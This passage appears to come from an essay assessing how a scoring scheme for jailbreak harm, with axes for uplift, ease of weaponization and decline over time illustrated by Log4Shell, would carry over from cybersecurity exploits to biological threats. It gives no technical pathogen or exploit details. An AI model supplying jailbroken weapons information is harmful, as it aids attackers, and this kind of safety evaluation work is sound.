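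The gain would also be harder to measure. Anthropic could run the exploit on a computer and check whether eight other models could write it too. Checking whether a biological protocol works may take weeks in a laboratory, and nobody should test the most dangerous ones. Assessors would have to rely more on expert judgement, and experts already disagree about which biology answers are harmful.

The ease-of-weaponization axis would also need rewriting for biology. In cybersecurity, a working exploit from a model is much of what an attacker needs. But a complete answer about a pathogen still leaves months of laboratory work, so a biology scale would have to account for both that work and prompting skill.

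The Log4Shell example is the part that applies least well to pathogens. Software flaws lose much of their value to attackers once defenders can detect and patch them, so it makes sense for the score to fall over time. But a method for making a pathogen can become public without anyone having a vaccine. A jailbreak that repeated the method would then add little to what attackers could already find, even though the danger would remain.
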